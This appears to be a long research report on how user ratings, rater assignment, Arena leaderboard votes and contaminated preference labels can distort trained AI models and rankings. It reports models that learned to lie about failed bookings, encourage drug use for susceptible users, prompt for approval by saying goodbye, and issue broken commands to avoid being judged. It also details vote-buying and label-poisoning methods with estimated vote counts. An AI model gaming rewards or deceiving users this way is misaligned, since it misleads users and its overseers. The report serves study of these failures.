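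Nobody paid for the ratings in the GPT-4o case, and nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that anyone coordinated them. The case is evidence that sincere approval can be a bad training target, and that a signal from ordinary users can help change the behaviour of a widely used model within one update. It is weaker evidence of how much the user ratings contributed to the harm. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and reported no test with that signal alone removed. The case also provides very little evidence about bribery. Bought ratings could enter training by the same route, but a briber would control only some of the ratings, and the GPT-4o update doesn't show how many would be enough to change a model's behaviour.

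Data from Anthropic suggest that the underlying problem is not limited to ChatGPT. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. These conversations got a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation.

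Users gave lower ratings when the harm had become visible. Approval was well below average in conversations where users had already acted on Claude's words or judgments and often seemed to regret it. It was above average where users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings given on the spot can't reflect consequences that come later or go unnoticed.

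Sharma and colleagues caution that people who rate conversations are not typical users, and that nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer. The preference for such responses may also weaken before it reaches the model. The researchers used a standard Anthropic preference model, trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best of up to 32 answers. This did not much change how common such responses were.

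### Choosing which honest people judge which answers

OpenAI took feedback from whoever clicked. An organisation that chooses who judges each answer has more control, and *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows how it could misuse that control without anyone lying. In the paper's model, community members judge whether an AI system's answers are safe. Fixed rules set how many answers each person judges, how many people judge each answer, and how many of those people come from each demographic group. Within these rules, a collector decides who judges what, knowing how people judged earlier answers but not how they will judge the new ones.

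In their example, Alice and Bob belong to the same demographic group and can each judge one of two answers, one about health and the other about politics. To add some illustrative numbers, suppose Alice calls 80% of health answers unsafe but only 20% of political ones, and Bob does the reverse. If Alice judges the political answer and Bob the health answer, each answer has a 20% chance of being labeled unsafe. If they swap, each has an 80% chance, and the probability that both are labeled unsafe rises from 4% to 64%.

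Both people are honest under either assignment. Each judges one answer, and each answer has one judge from the same group, so an audit that only counted participation would find no difference. A model trained on the second set of labels would learn to predict more danger. A collector who wanted a favourable verdict would make the opposite assignment.

Because workloads are fixed, the collector gains only from people whose harshness depends on the topic. If Alice were equally harsh on every topic, she would add the same number of extra "unsafe" labels wherever the collector sent her.

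Liu and colleagues tested the idea on existing judgments from DICES, a public dataset about the safety of chatbot answers. Their simulated collector used part of each person's record to predict that person's opinions, then chose three of the remaining judgments per answer to reveal for training. A small language model trained on these judgments then classified unseen answers as safe or unsafe. The table compares it with models trained on six assignments that followed the same rules but ignored people's past judgments. The first two rows use different splits of the same 350 items, and the other two come from a larger release of the dataset.

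| Test | Judges | Answers per judge | Change in share flagged unsafe (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 104 | 3 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Second split | 104 | 3 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| Larger release, 144 training answers | 144 | 3 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger release, 432 training answers | 144 | 9 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The effect is clear in the first and third tests. The second test's interval barely excludes zero, and its significance depends on how the researchers calculate the uncertainty. The fourth test's interval includes zero. An earlier version of the fourth test, with only two neutral assignments for comparison, gave an effect in the opposite direction, −5.5 points, with an interval from −17.0 to 3.6. Almost all of the difference between the two versions came from the choice of neutral assignments. In that test, models trained on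 different neutral assignments disagreed on 13% of answers, so who judges what can matter a good deal even when nobody is trying to steer the result.

How large a shift the collector can produce evidently depends on which answers are being judged, so the 63-point shift should not be taken as typical. The same people and method produced a shift of only 5 points on the other split. A second language model showed the same contrast, with shifts of 37 and 2.4 points.

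Results were steadier for ratings of video. In the second dataset, 48 people had rated how hazardous road scenes looked. The collector assigned each person 18 of 288 clips, with three people per clip, choosing the assignments to push a model's scores up in one run and down in another. Compared with neutral assignments, scores on unseen clips rose by 3.6 points out of 100 (interval 2.4 to 4.9) in the first run and fell by 3.5 (2.6 to 4.4) in the second. The share of clips that the model rated highly hazardous rose by 12.5 percentage points in the first and fell by 9.5 in the second. Using six raters per clip did not remove the effect.

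The collector could steer the models by knowing how each person reacted to particular clips. The upward and downward models were 7.0 points apart when the collector had each person's full history, and 2.3 points apart when it had only 16 past ratings per person linked to a name. The gap disappeared when the researchers kept everyone's history but scrambled which clips the reactions belonged to. Discarding rater identities would make this kind of steering harder, but would also rule out consistency checks.

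Liu and colleagues also tested a partial remedy. They used a public rule that ignored past judgments to fill half of the slots and let the collector fill the rest. The gap between the two video models fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, and a second type of image model showed a drop from 9.0 to 3.5. Every person still rated as many clips as before, so no data was lost. They report this test only for the videos.

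Another remedy set a quota for how many items each person judged from each group of similar content. On the videos, this reduced the gap to 5.0 points, from 6.5 under a rule that grouped clips without regard to similarity. On the chatbot answers it brought no measurable reduction, and by one measure it made the gap larger. Quotas help only if the groups match the topics people disagree on.

Liu and colleagues compared choosing judges with bribing them in 120 problems where someone wants particular majority verdicts on the DICES answers. In 29 of them, no assignment of honest judges could produce the desired verdicts. In the 87 that were possible and required some change, reassigning honest judges took between one and two new assignments for each judgment a briber would have had to flip. The calculation assumes that the person collecting the ratings knows everyone's opinions, which wouldn't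 be true in practice. Still, choosing judges can sometimes be nearly as effective as bribing them, and it creates no false labels that could be detected.

In an ordinary chatbot, users pick their own topics, so the company can't send Alice to the health answers, but it also doesn't have to follow the community's fixed workloads or quotas. If it knows which users are easily pleased by which kinds of answer, it could show them the rating buttons when they receive those answers. This is an analogy from Liu and colleagues' experiments, which did not test it.

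### When the model learns to court approval

So far, people have decided which users to ask for ratings. A model trained on approval can also learn to create the conditions in which users approve. It can learn this without wanting praise, because training reinforces whatever behavior earned a high score.

An early demonstration came from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-style ratings from other language models simulating users. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, because admitting an error brought bad ratings.

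In another setting, simulated users described problems such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from how they described themselves, and encouraged only them. The misleading ratings were concentrated in a group the model could identify, and nearly every rating from that group favoured the wrong behaviour. The same 2% spread evenly across users might have done little harm. Nobody in this experiment intended the result, but users could produce it deliberately through their upvotes.

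The obvious fixes had limited success. Adding safety training data did little, even when it made up 75% of the total. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying to talking users out of the trip. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their simulated users were unrealistic.

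Meta's experiment with hearts tested three versions of its chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The version trained hardest for hearts got 28% more of them than the baseline, a rise from about 0.10% of messages to 0.13%, but its helpfulness score fell 16%. A version trained less heavily for hearts got 9.7% more of them, and its helpfulness score fell 4%.

The extra hearts came partly from a cheerier tone and partly from saying goodbye. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations it repeatedly said goodbye to users who were still typing. People tend to give hearts at the end of a chat, so training had in effect taught the model to prompt for hearts by saying goodbye.

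Predicting hearts more accurately would not have prevented this, because a heart was a poor measure of whether an answer was useful. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the score from Meta's reward model already had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

A model can also learn to keep its failures from being judged. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures didn't count against it. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting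 broken commands as failures, and the second by changing how it calculated the reward. Both behaviors resemble a business asking only its happy customers for reviews, except that the model influenced which of its work was judged rather than which users judged it.

In these cases, people or programs rewarded the wrong thing. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes how training can go wrong even when every judge correctly picks the better answer. If a model's better answers also happen to promote a brand, judges will choose them for their quality. The labels don't record why the judges chose those answers, so the reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers that promote the brand.

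To test this, the researchers trained a model to give both good and poor answers to prompts containing the words "can you". Only the good answers mentioned "AI", often for no reason. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a training pair. In 41.2% of the pairs, only the winner contained the keyword, while in 0.12% only the loser did. Human judges produced a similar split, 36.1% to 1.3%. GPT-4.1 didn't favor the keyword itself, since it chose the answer without "AI" 79% of the time when two answers had similar content.

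The reward model trained on these pairs scored the answer with the keyword higher in 77% of similar comparisons. After reinforcement learning, the share of the model's answers that contained "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. DPO, which skips the separate reward model, produced the same result. A different selection method, in which a reward model picks the best of several answers, amplified nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, sexist claims, and statements in favour of the model's own survival.

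Even a weak link between quality and bias was enough to make the bias grow. When the biased answers were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 tripled the bias, from 11% to 33%. When biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, the bias did not grow. The researchers also mixed pairs in which only the winner had the keyword into ordinary preference data. When these pairs made up only 5% of the total, the bias grew about as much as it had with the original dataset.

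Bad labels alone had a smaller effect. Hahm and colleagues used the biased reward model data to train two ordinary models that had no built-in link between quality and the keyword. The keyword's frequency rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. A clean reward model also did not protect the rigged model. Four independent reward models gave the keyword lower scores when all else was equal, but still scored the answers that contained it higher because those answers were better.

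This makes the problem hard to fix. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features limited the keyword to 59% and 67% of answers, but the models trained with them beat the starting model in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. A model trained with a third reward model won more than 90% of comparisons but used the keyword in every answer. Repeatedly collecting new labels eventually slowed the growth of the bias but also lowered quality somewhat. A test for the pattern had a false positive rate of 56%.

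Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and bias on purpose, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. A company might also build it on purpose, for instance by planting well-written examples in the training data to get its brand into a model's best answers. If this worked, the company might not have to pay any of the people who later judge those answers.

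## How many bought votes would it take to raise a model on a public leaderboard?

In a simulation on Arena's past votes, moving a leading model up one place took about 300 to 1,200 dishonest votes. Voters would have to go through tens of thousands of comparisons to cast them, because any one model seldom appears. The simulation used old data and left out most of Arena's defences.

### Who gains from a higher rank

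A high rank gives developers publicity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena says it gets tens of millions of visitors a month, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

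Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and launched a paid evaluation service in September 2025. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the service's revenue grew from $30 million to $100 million a year, although The Next Web points out that customers pay for what they use, so the revenue may not recur. In October 2026, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

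Traders can profit from a rank too. On the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, people buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Both sites offer monthly contracts on which company or model will top Arena's text leaderboard. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) gives the trading volumes:

| Month | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
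| December 2025 | $36.3 million | $471,000 |
| February 2026 | $22.5 million | $3.2 million |
| June 2026 | $22.3 million | $56,000 |
| September 2026 | $4.2 million | $254,000 |
| October 2026 | $4.2 million | $97,000 |

Trading has shrunk since the winter. By November 24, trading in the November contracts totaled about $1.95 million across the two sites. Volume also overstates what a manipulator could win, since the same contract can change hands several times and a large order pushes up the price.

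The payoff can still be large compared with the stake. On November 24, Polymarket's prices implied a 1.45% chance that Anthropic would finish the month in first place. A trader who managed to buy $1,000 of Anthropic contracts at that price would have collected about $69,000 if an Anthropic model had come first.

A developer wants a rank that lasts, while a trader needs it only when the prediction market checks the leaderboard. For December 2026, Kalshi checks at 10 a.m. Eastern time on the last day of the month and Polymarket checks at noon. Kalshi's traders bet on a particular model, whereas Polymarket's bet on a company. On November 24, Google's models held the top three places, and Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 11 points. If those two had swapped places, Kalshi's result would have changed but Polymarket's would not have.

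### Hidden names protect the ranking only partly

Bought votes can work even when a leaderboard hides the models' names until after the vote, because models differ in vocabulary, length and layout, and software can learn the differences. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the words in each answer. For most of the models they tested, the classifiers could tell the target model's answers from other models' answers more than 95% of the time.

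That test was easier than the real task because half of the answers came from the target. Suppose a board has 129 models that appear equally often, and the classifier gives a false alarm in 5% of the comparisons that don't include the target. In 1,000 comparisons, it will spot the target about 15 times and raise about 49 false alarms. A false alarm mostly wastes a vote on another model, so it slows manipulation without preventing it.

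Fleisig and colleagues' method was right more than 80% of the time for most of the seven openly downloadable models they tried, but only 40% to 50% of the time for three OpenAI models, where guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Hiding model names may therefore work fairly well against outsiders who want to manipulate votes on a closed model. It works less well against the model's own developer, who can check an answer against its records of what the model wrote, as Huang and colleagues point out.

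Arena discards votes when an answer reveals the model's name. That catches the crudest way of identifying a model, but not recognition by style.

### A vote between two other models can still move a third

A small example shows how Arena's joint estimate of the models' strengths lets a vote on two of them change the rank of a third. Visitors have voted 100 times on each pair of three models:

| Pair | Votes |
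|---|---|
| A against B | 48 to 52 |
| A against C | 60 to 40 |
| B against C | 60 to 40 |

The Bradley-Terry formula puts B about 9 points ahead of A. Suppose someone adds *k* votes for C over B. How large must *k* be for A to tie B?

If A and B are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of beating the other, and both have the same chance, *q*, of beating C. The best-fitting strengths always reproduce each model's total number of wins. A has 108 wins and B has 112, so

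A: 108 = 50 + 100q, which gives q = 0.58

B: 112 = 50 + (100 + k)q, which gives k = 6.9

Seven votes for C over B put A narrowly in first place, although A wasn't in any of those matchups. The votes make B look weaker and C stronger, so A's 60-to-40 win over C counts for more.

Voting for A directly against B would have been more efficient, taking only five votes. But opportunities to vote directly are rare on a large board. If all 427 models on Arena's text board were equally likely to appear, a given model would be in only one of every 214 comparisons. Votes in the other 213 each have a weaker effect, but a voter can make up for that by casting many more of them.

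Fleisig and colleagues trace this weakness to the Borda count, an election rule that ranks candidates by their average chance of beating the others. Earlier research had shown that Bradley-Terry scores implicitly follow the same rule. Political scientists have documented two kinds of manipulation in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count in some elections, and both have an equivalent on an AI leaderboard. Voters mark down their favourite's main rival, and factions put up extra candidates to change the order of the existing ones.

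### What it took in simulations

Huang and colleagues replayed about 1.7 million real Arena votes and added a simulated voter who abstained unless the target model seemed to be present. They assumed the voter identified the target with 95% accuracy and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 comparisons.

| Move | Dishonest votes | Comparisons viewed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
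| 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| 4th to 3rd | 1,236 | 24,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues summarise their results as under 1,000 votes to move a model one place, but the climb from fourth to third took more. The 24,000 comparisons listed for that climb may be an error, since that row has 19 comparisons per vote and every other row has between 56 and 79. Moving a model down can take more votes. Pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125, probably in part because it already had more than 77,000 votes, compared with fewer than 15,000 for the model in first place.

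A voter who views 45,000 comparisons to cast 696 votes wastes most of that effort. Min and colleagues used Arena's historical votes on 129 models to test how far a voter could raise a target model by voting on every pair instead. With 20,000 new votes, a voter who favoured the target only in comparisons that included it raised it by four places on average. A voter who also chose whichever result helped the target most in other comparisons raised it by about ten.

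The two papers count votes differently. The 20,000 votes in Min and colleagues' simulation correspond to comparisons viewed in the table above, so they take less effort than the 45,000 comparisons needed to move a model from second place to first.

The ten-place gain came under ideal conditions, in which the voter always knew which models were competing and nobody else was voting. Min and colleagues then made the task harder in several ways:

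- When the voter couldn't identify the models in half of the comparisons, the gain fell to between four and six places.
- When the target never appeared at all, it still rose by five or six places, entirely through votes on other models.
- When other people cast 100,000 ordinary votes at the same time, the target lost only about one place of its gain.

The last result suggests that honest votes dilute a campaign slowly. However, the target model in these tests started in about 92nd place, and a rise to 82nd would have little publicity value.

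Min and colleagues also ran a smaller but more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, in which the voter had to use a trained classifier to identify the models. The voter raised a model by an average of five places with Arena's full voting records and three places with only the public scores.

Fleisig and colleagues published the newest of these simulations in November 2026. They used about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models and allowed up to 10,000 strategic votes. Command R rose from 41st place to 21st, the largest gain from voting. Of the 55 models, 23 could rise more than ten places, and every model below second could rise at least one. Gains of two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes.

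A simpler voting rule moved models by at most 15 places, but it lifted 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the more elaborate method. It also required much less computation.

Fleisig and colleagues also report gains of up to 45 places, but these didn't come from dishonest votes. They combined two other methods:

- Choosing the prompts. A voter asks questions of a kind the target handles well, then judges the answers honestly. One model rose from 33rd to 18th in this way through prompts in Hungarian.
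- Adding models. A developer enters copies of a model that usually loses to the target but beats the target's rivals. Ten copies raised one model from 19th to 4th, although gains of one to seven places were more typical.

Even with both methods, only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten places. Choosing the prompts is the harder of the two to object to, because every vote is sincere. It resembles the selective requests described earlier, but it selects questions rather than people.

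### When the leaders are almost tied, a handful of votes is enough

The lowest figures come from Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. They looked for the smallest change to a set of votes that would alter the ranking. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, they could change which model ranked first by reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine.

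These figures aren't estimates of how many votes a campaign would need, because the researchers could see every vote and choose the most influential changes. An Arena visitor has to vote on whatever pair comes up and can't delete or reverse other people's votes. Reversing a vote is like paying someone who would have chosen the other answer, and adding one is like bringing in a new paid voter.

Added votes were often the least effective of the three. On two other Arena datasets, one for questions about images and one for web development, even adding votes equal to 5% of the total (about 1,500 and 500 votes, respectively) did not change first place. In the web development data, though, six added votes were enough to swap the models in 12th and 13th place.

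The contrast depends mostly on how close the neighbouring models are. When two models are nearly tied, their order is weak evidence of quality, and a few honest votes could also reverse it. Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test, in which the lower model had to move ahead by more than the margin of error. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place in the main dataset, for instance, it took 26 added votes instead of two.

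Near-ties also occur on boards with far more votes. Arena (2026) used more than three million votes to calculate its board for questions about software and IT services, and on November 22, 2026, the leader was one point ahead of the second model. A careful reader would call that a tie, but an advertisement saying "ranked first" wouldn't mention the margin. Kalshi, a prediction market, uses the higher score to break ties in rank.

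Oyarhoseini and colleagues ran one test closer to a voter's situation. Their program received up to 120 comparisons, one at a time, and tried to push a model into or out of a chosen group at the top of the ranking. It needed about 74 votes on average, compared with 92 for the method of Min and colleagues. These averages cover seven datasets, including professional basketball and tennis results, so they are weak evidence about Arena's own leaderboard.

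### How far do these numbers apply to Arena now?

Arena's text board has more than five times as many votes as Huang and colleagues used, which makes it look much safer. But it also has more than three times as many models. Since each vote involves two models, the average number of votes per model is twice the total divided by the number of models:

| Data | Votes | Models | Average votes per model |
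|---|---|---|---|
| Oyarhoseini and colleagues | 57,477 | 64 | 1,800 |
| Fleisig and colleagues | about 100,000 | 55 | 3,600 |
| Min and colleagues | about 1.7 million | 129 | 26,000 |
| Arena's text board, November 2026 | 9.2 million | 427 | 43,000 |

By this measure, the current leaderboard is only about 1.6 times as well protected as the one in the older simulations, though about 12 times as well protected as Fleisig and colleagues' data. Averages also hide differences between models. A new model can enter the leaderboard with 1,000 votes, and the newest models often compete for first place.

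For a rough estimate, suppose a model has 20,000 honest votes and wins 70% of its comparisons. By the earlier formula, raising its score by 7 points, the gap between first and second place on November 22, would take about 580 bought votes, or 2.8% of its new total. Closing a one-point gap would take about 80, and closing the 20-point gap between the best-placed Anthropic model and the leader would take about 1,700. The prediction markets use a version of the leaderboard that doesn't adjust for the style of the answers, where the gaps may differ.

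The estimate of 580 votes treats all opponents as a single typical one and ignores honest votes that arrive in the meantime, but it is close to the 696 votes that Huang and colleagues needed to move a model from second to first. Arena's growth has mainly increased the number of comparisons a voter must view. If all 427 models appeared equally often, casting 580 votes would mean viewing about 124,000 comparisons. The number could be lower because Arena shows newly released models more often.

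Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed for a given gain grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, which allows a second estimate. If that holds, the 2,000 votes for a gain of two or three places become about 185,000 on the present board. Those votes are on any pair of models, so the comparable figure is the 124,000 comparisons, and the two estimates roughly agree. But the researchers tested only datasets between a quarter and twice the size of their own, and the present board is more than 90 times as large as that dataset.

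Places near the top are usually harder to gain. In Fleisig and colleagues' simulation, the models in second to fourth place were among the hardest to raise, partly because they already had many votes. The best predictor of how easily a model rose was how many others scored within 50 points above it. By that standard, the top of the current leaderboard looks vulnerable, because only 26 points separated first place from tenth on November 22. A gain of 7 points would have moved the tenth-placed model to fifth.

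The defences that the simulations left out could matter more than any of this. Huang and colleagues report that Arena already had bot protection, limits on voting speed and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and tests to tell people from programs. A limit on each visitor's daily votes would seriously hinder one person who has to view 124,000 comparisons, but it would be less of an obstacle for 1,000 paid people who each have to view 124. Huang and colleagues concede that it would be almost impossible to completely stop a well-resourced opponent, who could hire many people to cast legitimate votes.

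### Has anyone bought votes on Arena?

In a January 2025 note included in Huang and colleagues' paper, Arena said it was "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard". Arena was well placed to know, because it holds the voting records. Its three co-founders, Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica, had an interest in the leaderboard's reputation, though they also co-wrote this paper about its weaknesses.

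The later simulations, by Min and colleagues and by Fleisig and colleagues, didn't involve a real campaign either. Both groups deliberately avoided the live rankings and manipulated votes only in copies of old data.

This is weak evidence that manipulation doesn't happen. Arena could report only what it had noticed, and a few hundred paid voters who voted honestly most of the time would look much like ordinary visitors. The note is also nearly two years old, from when Arena was still a university project. Arena is now a company, and its rankings settle contracts with millions of dollars in monthly trading. The motive to cheat has probably grown, though that doesn't show that anyone has cheated.

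### Developers can also gain by publishing only their best result

A developer may not need to buy votes if it can test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one that scores best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues criticized Arena for allowing this and identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also argued that Arena showed some companies' models more often, gave those companies more data and retired other models without announcing it.

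Even when every vote is honest, part of the advantage from this practice comes from luck. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, each with 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Chance will typically move each score by about 11 points in either direction, and the best of the ten will score about 17 points too high on average. In the earlier example of two equal models, 50 bought votes in 1,000 produced the same lead. With 27 versions, the average gain from luck is about 22 points.

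The 17 points gained by luck should disappear if Arena calculates the published score only from votes cast after the release, whereas the effect of bought votes lasts. If the versions also differ in quality, the developer has picked the one that Arena's visitors really prefer, and part of its lead will last. Whether this is unfair depends on whether rivals had the same chance to test and whether the visitors' preferences are a good guide to quality.

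Arena rejected much of the criticism, saying that it had openly described its private testing since March 2024 and that every developer was welcome to submit more models. It argued that if one company chose to test more versions than another, that didn't mean Arena had treated the second unfairly. It saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models that the public couldn't try. It also objected that a simulation in the paper treated the versions as equally good, so that only luck could separate them. Fleisig and colleagues say the extent of the problem is debated.

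The complaint about retired models has some independent support. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and all its votes from their main Arena dataset, 28 of the remaining models changed places. One moved ten places, and the membership of the top ten changed. This shows that retiring a model can affect the rankings as much as thousands of votes, though it doesn't show that Arena chose which models to retire in order to help anyone.

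Arena now also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. According to IT之家, Arena said in its October 2026 funding announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it was beginning to fill that role. This income gives Arena a strong reason to keep its rankings credible, since a discredited leaderboard would be worth little to its customers, but also a reason to keep offering them the private tests that Singh and colleagues criticised.

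## How much contaminated preference data does it take to change a trained model?

In published experiments, models have changed when anywhere from under 1% to about a third of the preference data was contaminated. Much of the difference depends on whether the bad labels share a bias. Labels that all favour one brand, claim or habit can have an effect at a few percent of the data, while random errors do serious damage only when there are many of them.

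### Random errors weaken a reward model slowly

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect of random label errors by adding them to HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs of chatbot answers. Each pair has a label for the answer that an annotator preferred. Wu swapped the labels on 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs, then trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the results.

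Corruption reduces the reward margin, the average amount by which the reward model scores the preferred answer above the other one. The margin halved at 16.3% corruption for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. These swaps were in addition to errors already in the dataset, which Wu puts at 10% to 15% of labels. Commercial reward models are usually much larger than either of these and may tolerate more corruption.

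*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar tolerance. On a benchmark where guessing scores about 0.5, a reward model scored 0.804 when 25% of its training labels were random and 0.757 when 50% were. In a choice between two answers, about half of all random labels are correct by chance, so 50% random labels are roughly equivalent to 25% swapped ones. The result is therefore compatible with Wu's, in which reward models did no better than guessing when 50% of labels were swapped.

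### Why ordinary accuracy misses the damage

Developers commonly check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. In Wu's experiment, this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, but by 17.4 at 50%.

Accuracy measures whether a reward model scores the preferred answer higher, but not by how much. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between their scores is 2.2. If someone swaps 20% of the labels at random, A wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons and the gap shrinks by more than half, to 1.05. The reward model still ranks A first, so its accuracy on this pair is perfect.

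Training uses the gap between answers' scores as well as their order. When the gap is small, the penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents more of the improvement, and irrelevant features have relatively more influence on the score. Length was one such feature in Wu's data, and its correlation with an answer's score rose from 0.16 in the clean model to 0.29 at 30% corruption. Even at 50%, where the labels contained no information, longer answers still tended to rank higher.

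Accuracy can also change little when many individual rankings change, because gains offset losses. At 10% corruption, the smaller reward model ranked about 11% of test pairs in the opposite order from the clean model. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals might also have appeared between two clean training runs.

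To see whether the damage would reach a chatbot's answers, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Corrupted reward models picked the answer they scored highest from groups of up to 64, and a clean reward model graded the picks. The picks' advantage over random choice shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption it was gone. The corrupted models' own scores for the picks still rose as the groups got larger, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the problem. Wu did not train the language model further in this test, and doing so could make the damage worse.

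It also mattered which labels were wrong. Wu swapped 30% of the labels in two other ways, choosing either the pairs with the clearest winners or the closest pairs. Swapping the clear pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping the close ones nearly destroyed it. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. This only partly fits the Bradley-Terry weighting, which gives a false label the most influence when the reward model is confident in the other answer. Under that weighting, we would expect swapping the clear pairs to do more damage than Wu found.

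### People rarely notice when someone swaps their judgment

Wu also tested whether raters would notice such errors in their own labels. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, a new page showed the answer they had chosen and asked why they chose it. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead.

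The 50 participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four of theirs. One participant picked an explanation of why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer instead, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

This doesn't mean that 91% of the participants' preferences changed. Only 21% of the written reasons clearly drew on the swapped answer, while 34.5% described the answer the person had actually chosen and 35.5% were too vague to classify. The page also showed one answer at a time, whereas professional rating tools often keep both visible. Still, the study suggests that asking raters to review their labels would be a weak check against a vendor altering them.

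Using AI models as judges wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When Wu openly pressured the models by saying that the rejected answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

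### How a small one-sided share gains force

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, each offering a choice between a cheerful answer and a plain one, and someone buys 1,000 of the labels (1%) to favour cheerfulness. If the remaining labels split evenly, cheerful answers win 50.5% of the comparisons. By the earlier formula for bought votes, that produces a score gap of only 0.02.

Now suppose that 1,000 bought labels all favour answers recommending one brand of running shoe, and only 500 honest labels concern that brand. If the honest labels are evenly split, 83% of the combined labels favour the brand, and the score gap is 1.6, which is 80 times as large as in the previous case. Adding a million honest pairs about other subjects would cut the overall contamination rate to about 0.1%, but it might barely change what the reward model learns about the shoe.

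Training then acts on the score gap. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the conditions under which this makes a trait more common. In the simplest case, every answer with the trait earns the same extra score, and an extra 0.1 can multiply the trait's odds by 2.7, as in the earlier example. A trait found in 20% of answers then rises to 40%, but one found in 0.1% rises only to about 0.3%. Bought labels therefore have more effect if the model already shows the favoured behaviour fairly often.

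Answers with the same trait can have different scores. Under strong training, a few answers with extremely high scores can make a trait more common even if its average score is low. This is how training comes to favor whatever the reward model overrates.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, public reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to those that corrected the mistake. When the researchers used a reward model to select the best of several answers, increasing the number of candidates made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. So selection strengthened whichever tendency the reward model already had, and it would have strengthened a clean preference for accuracy in the same way.

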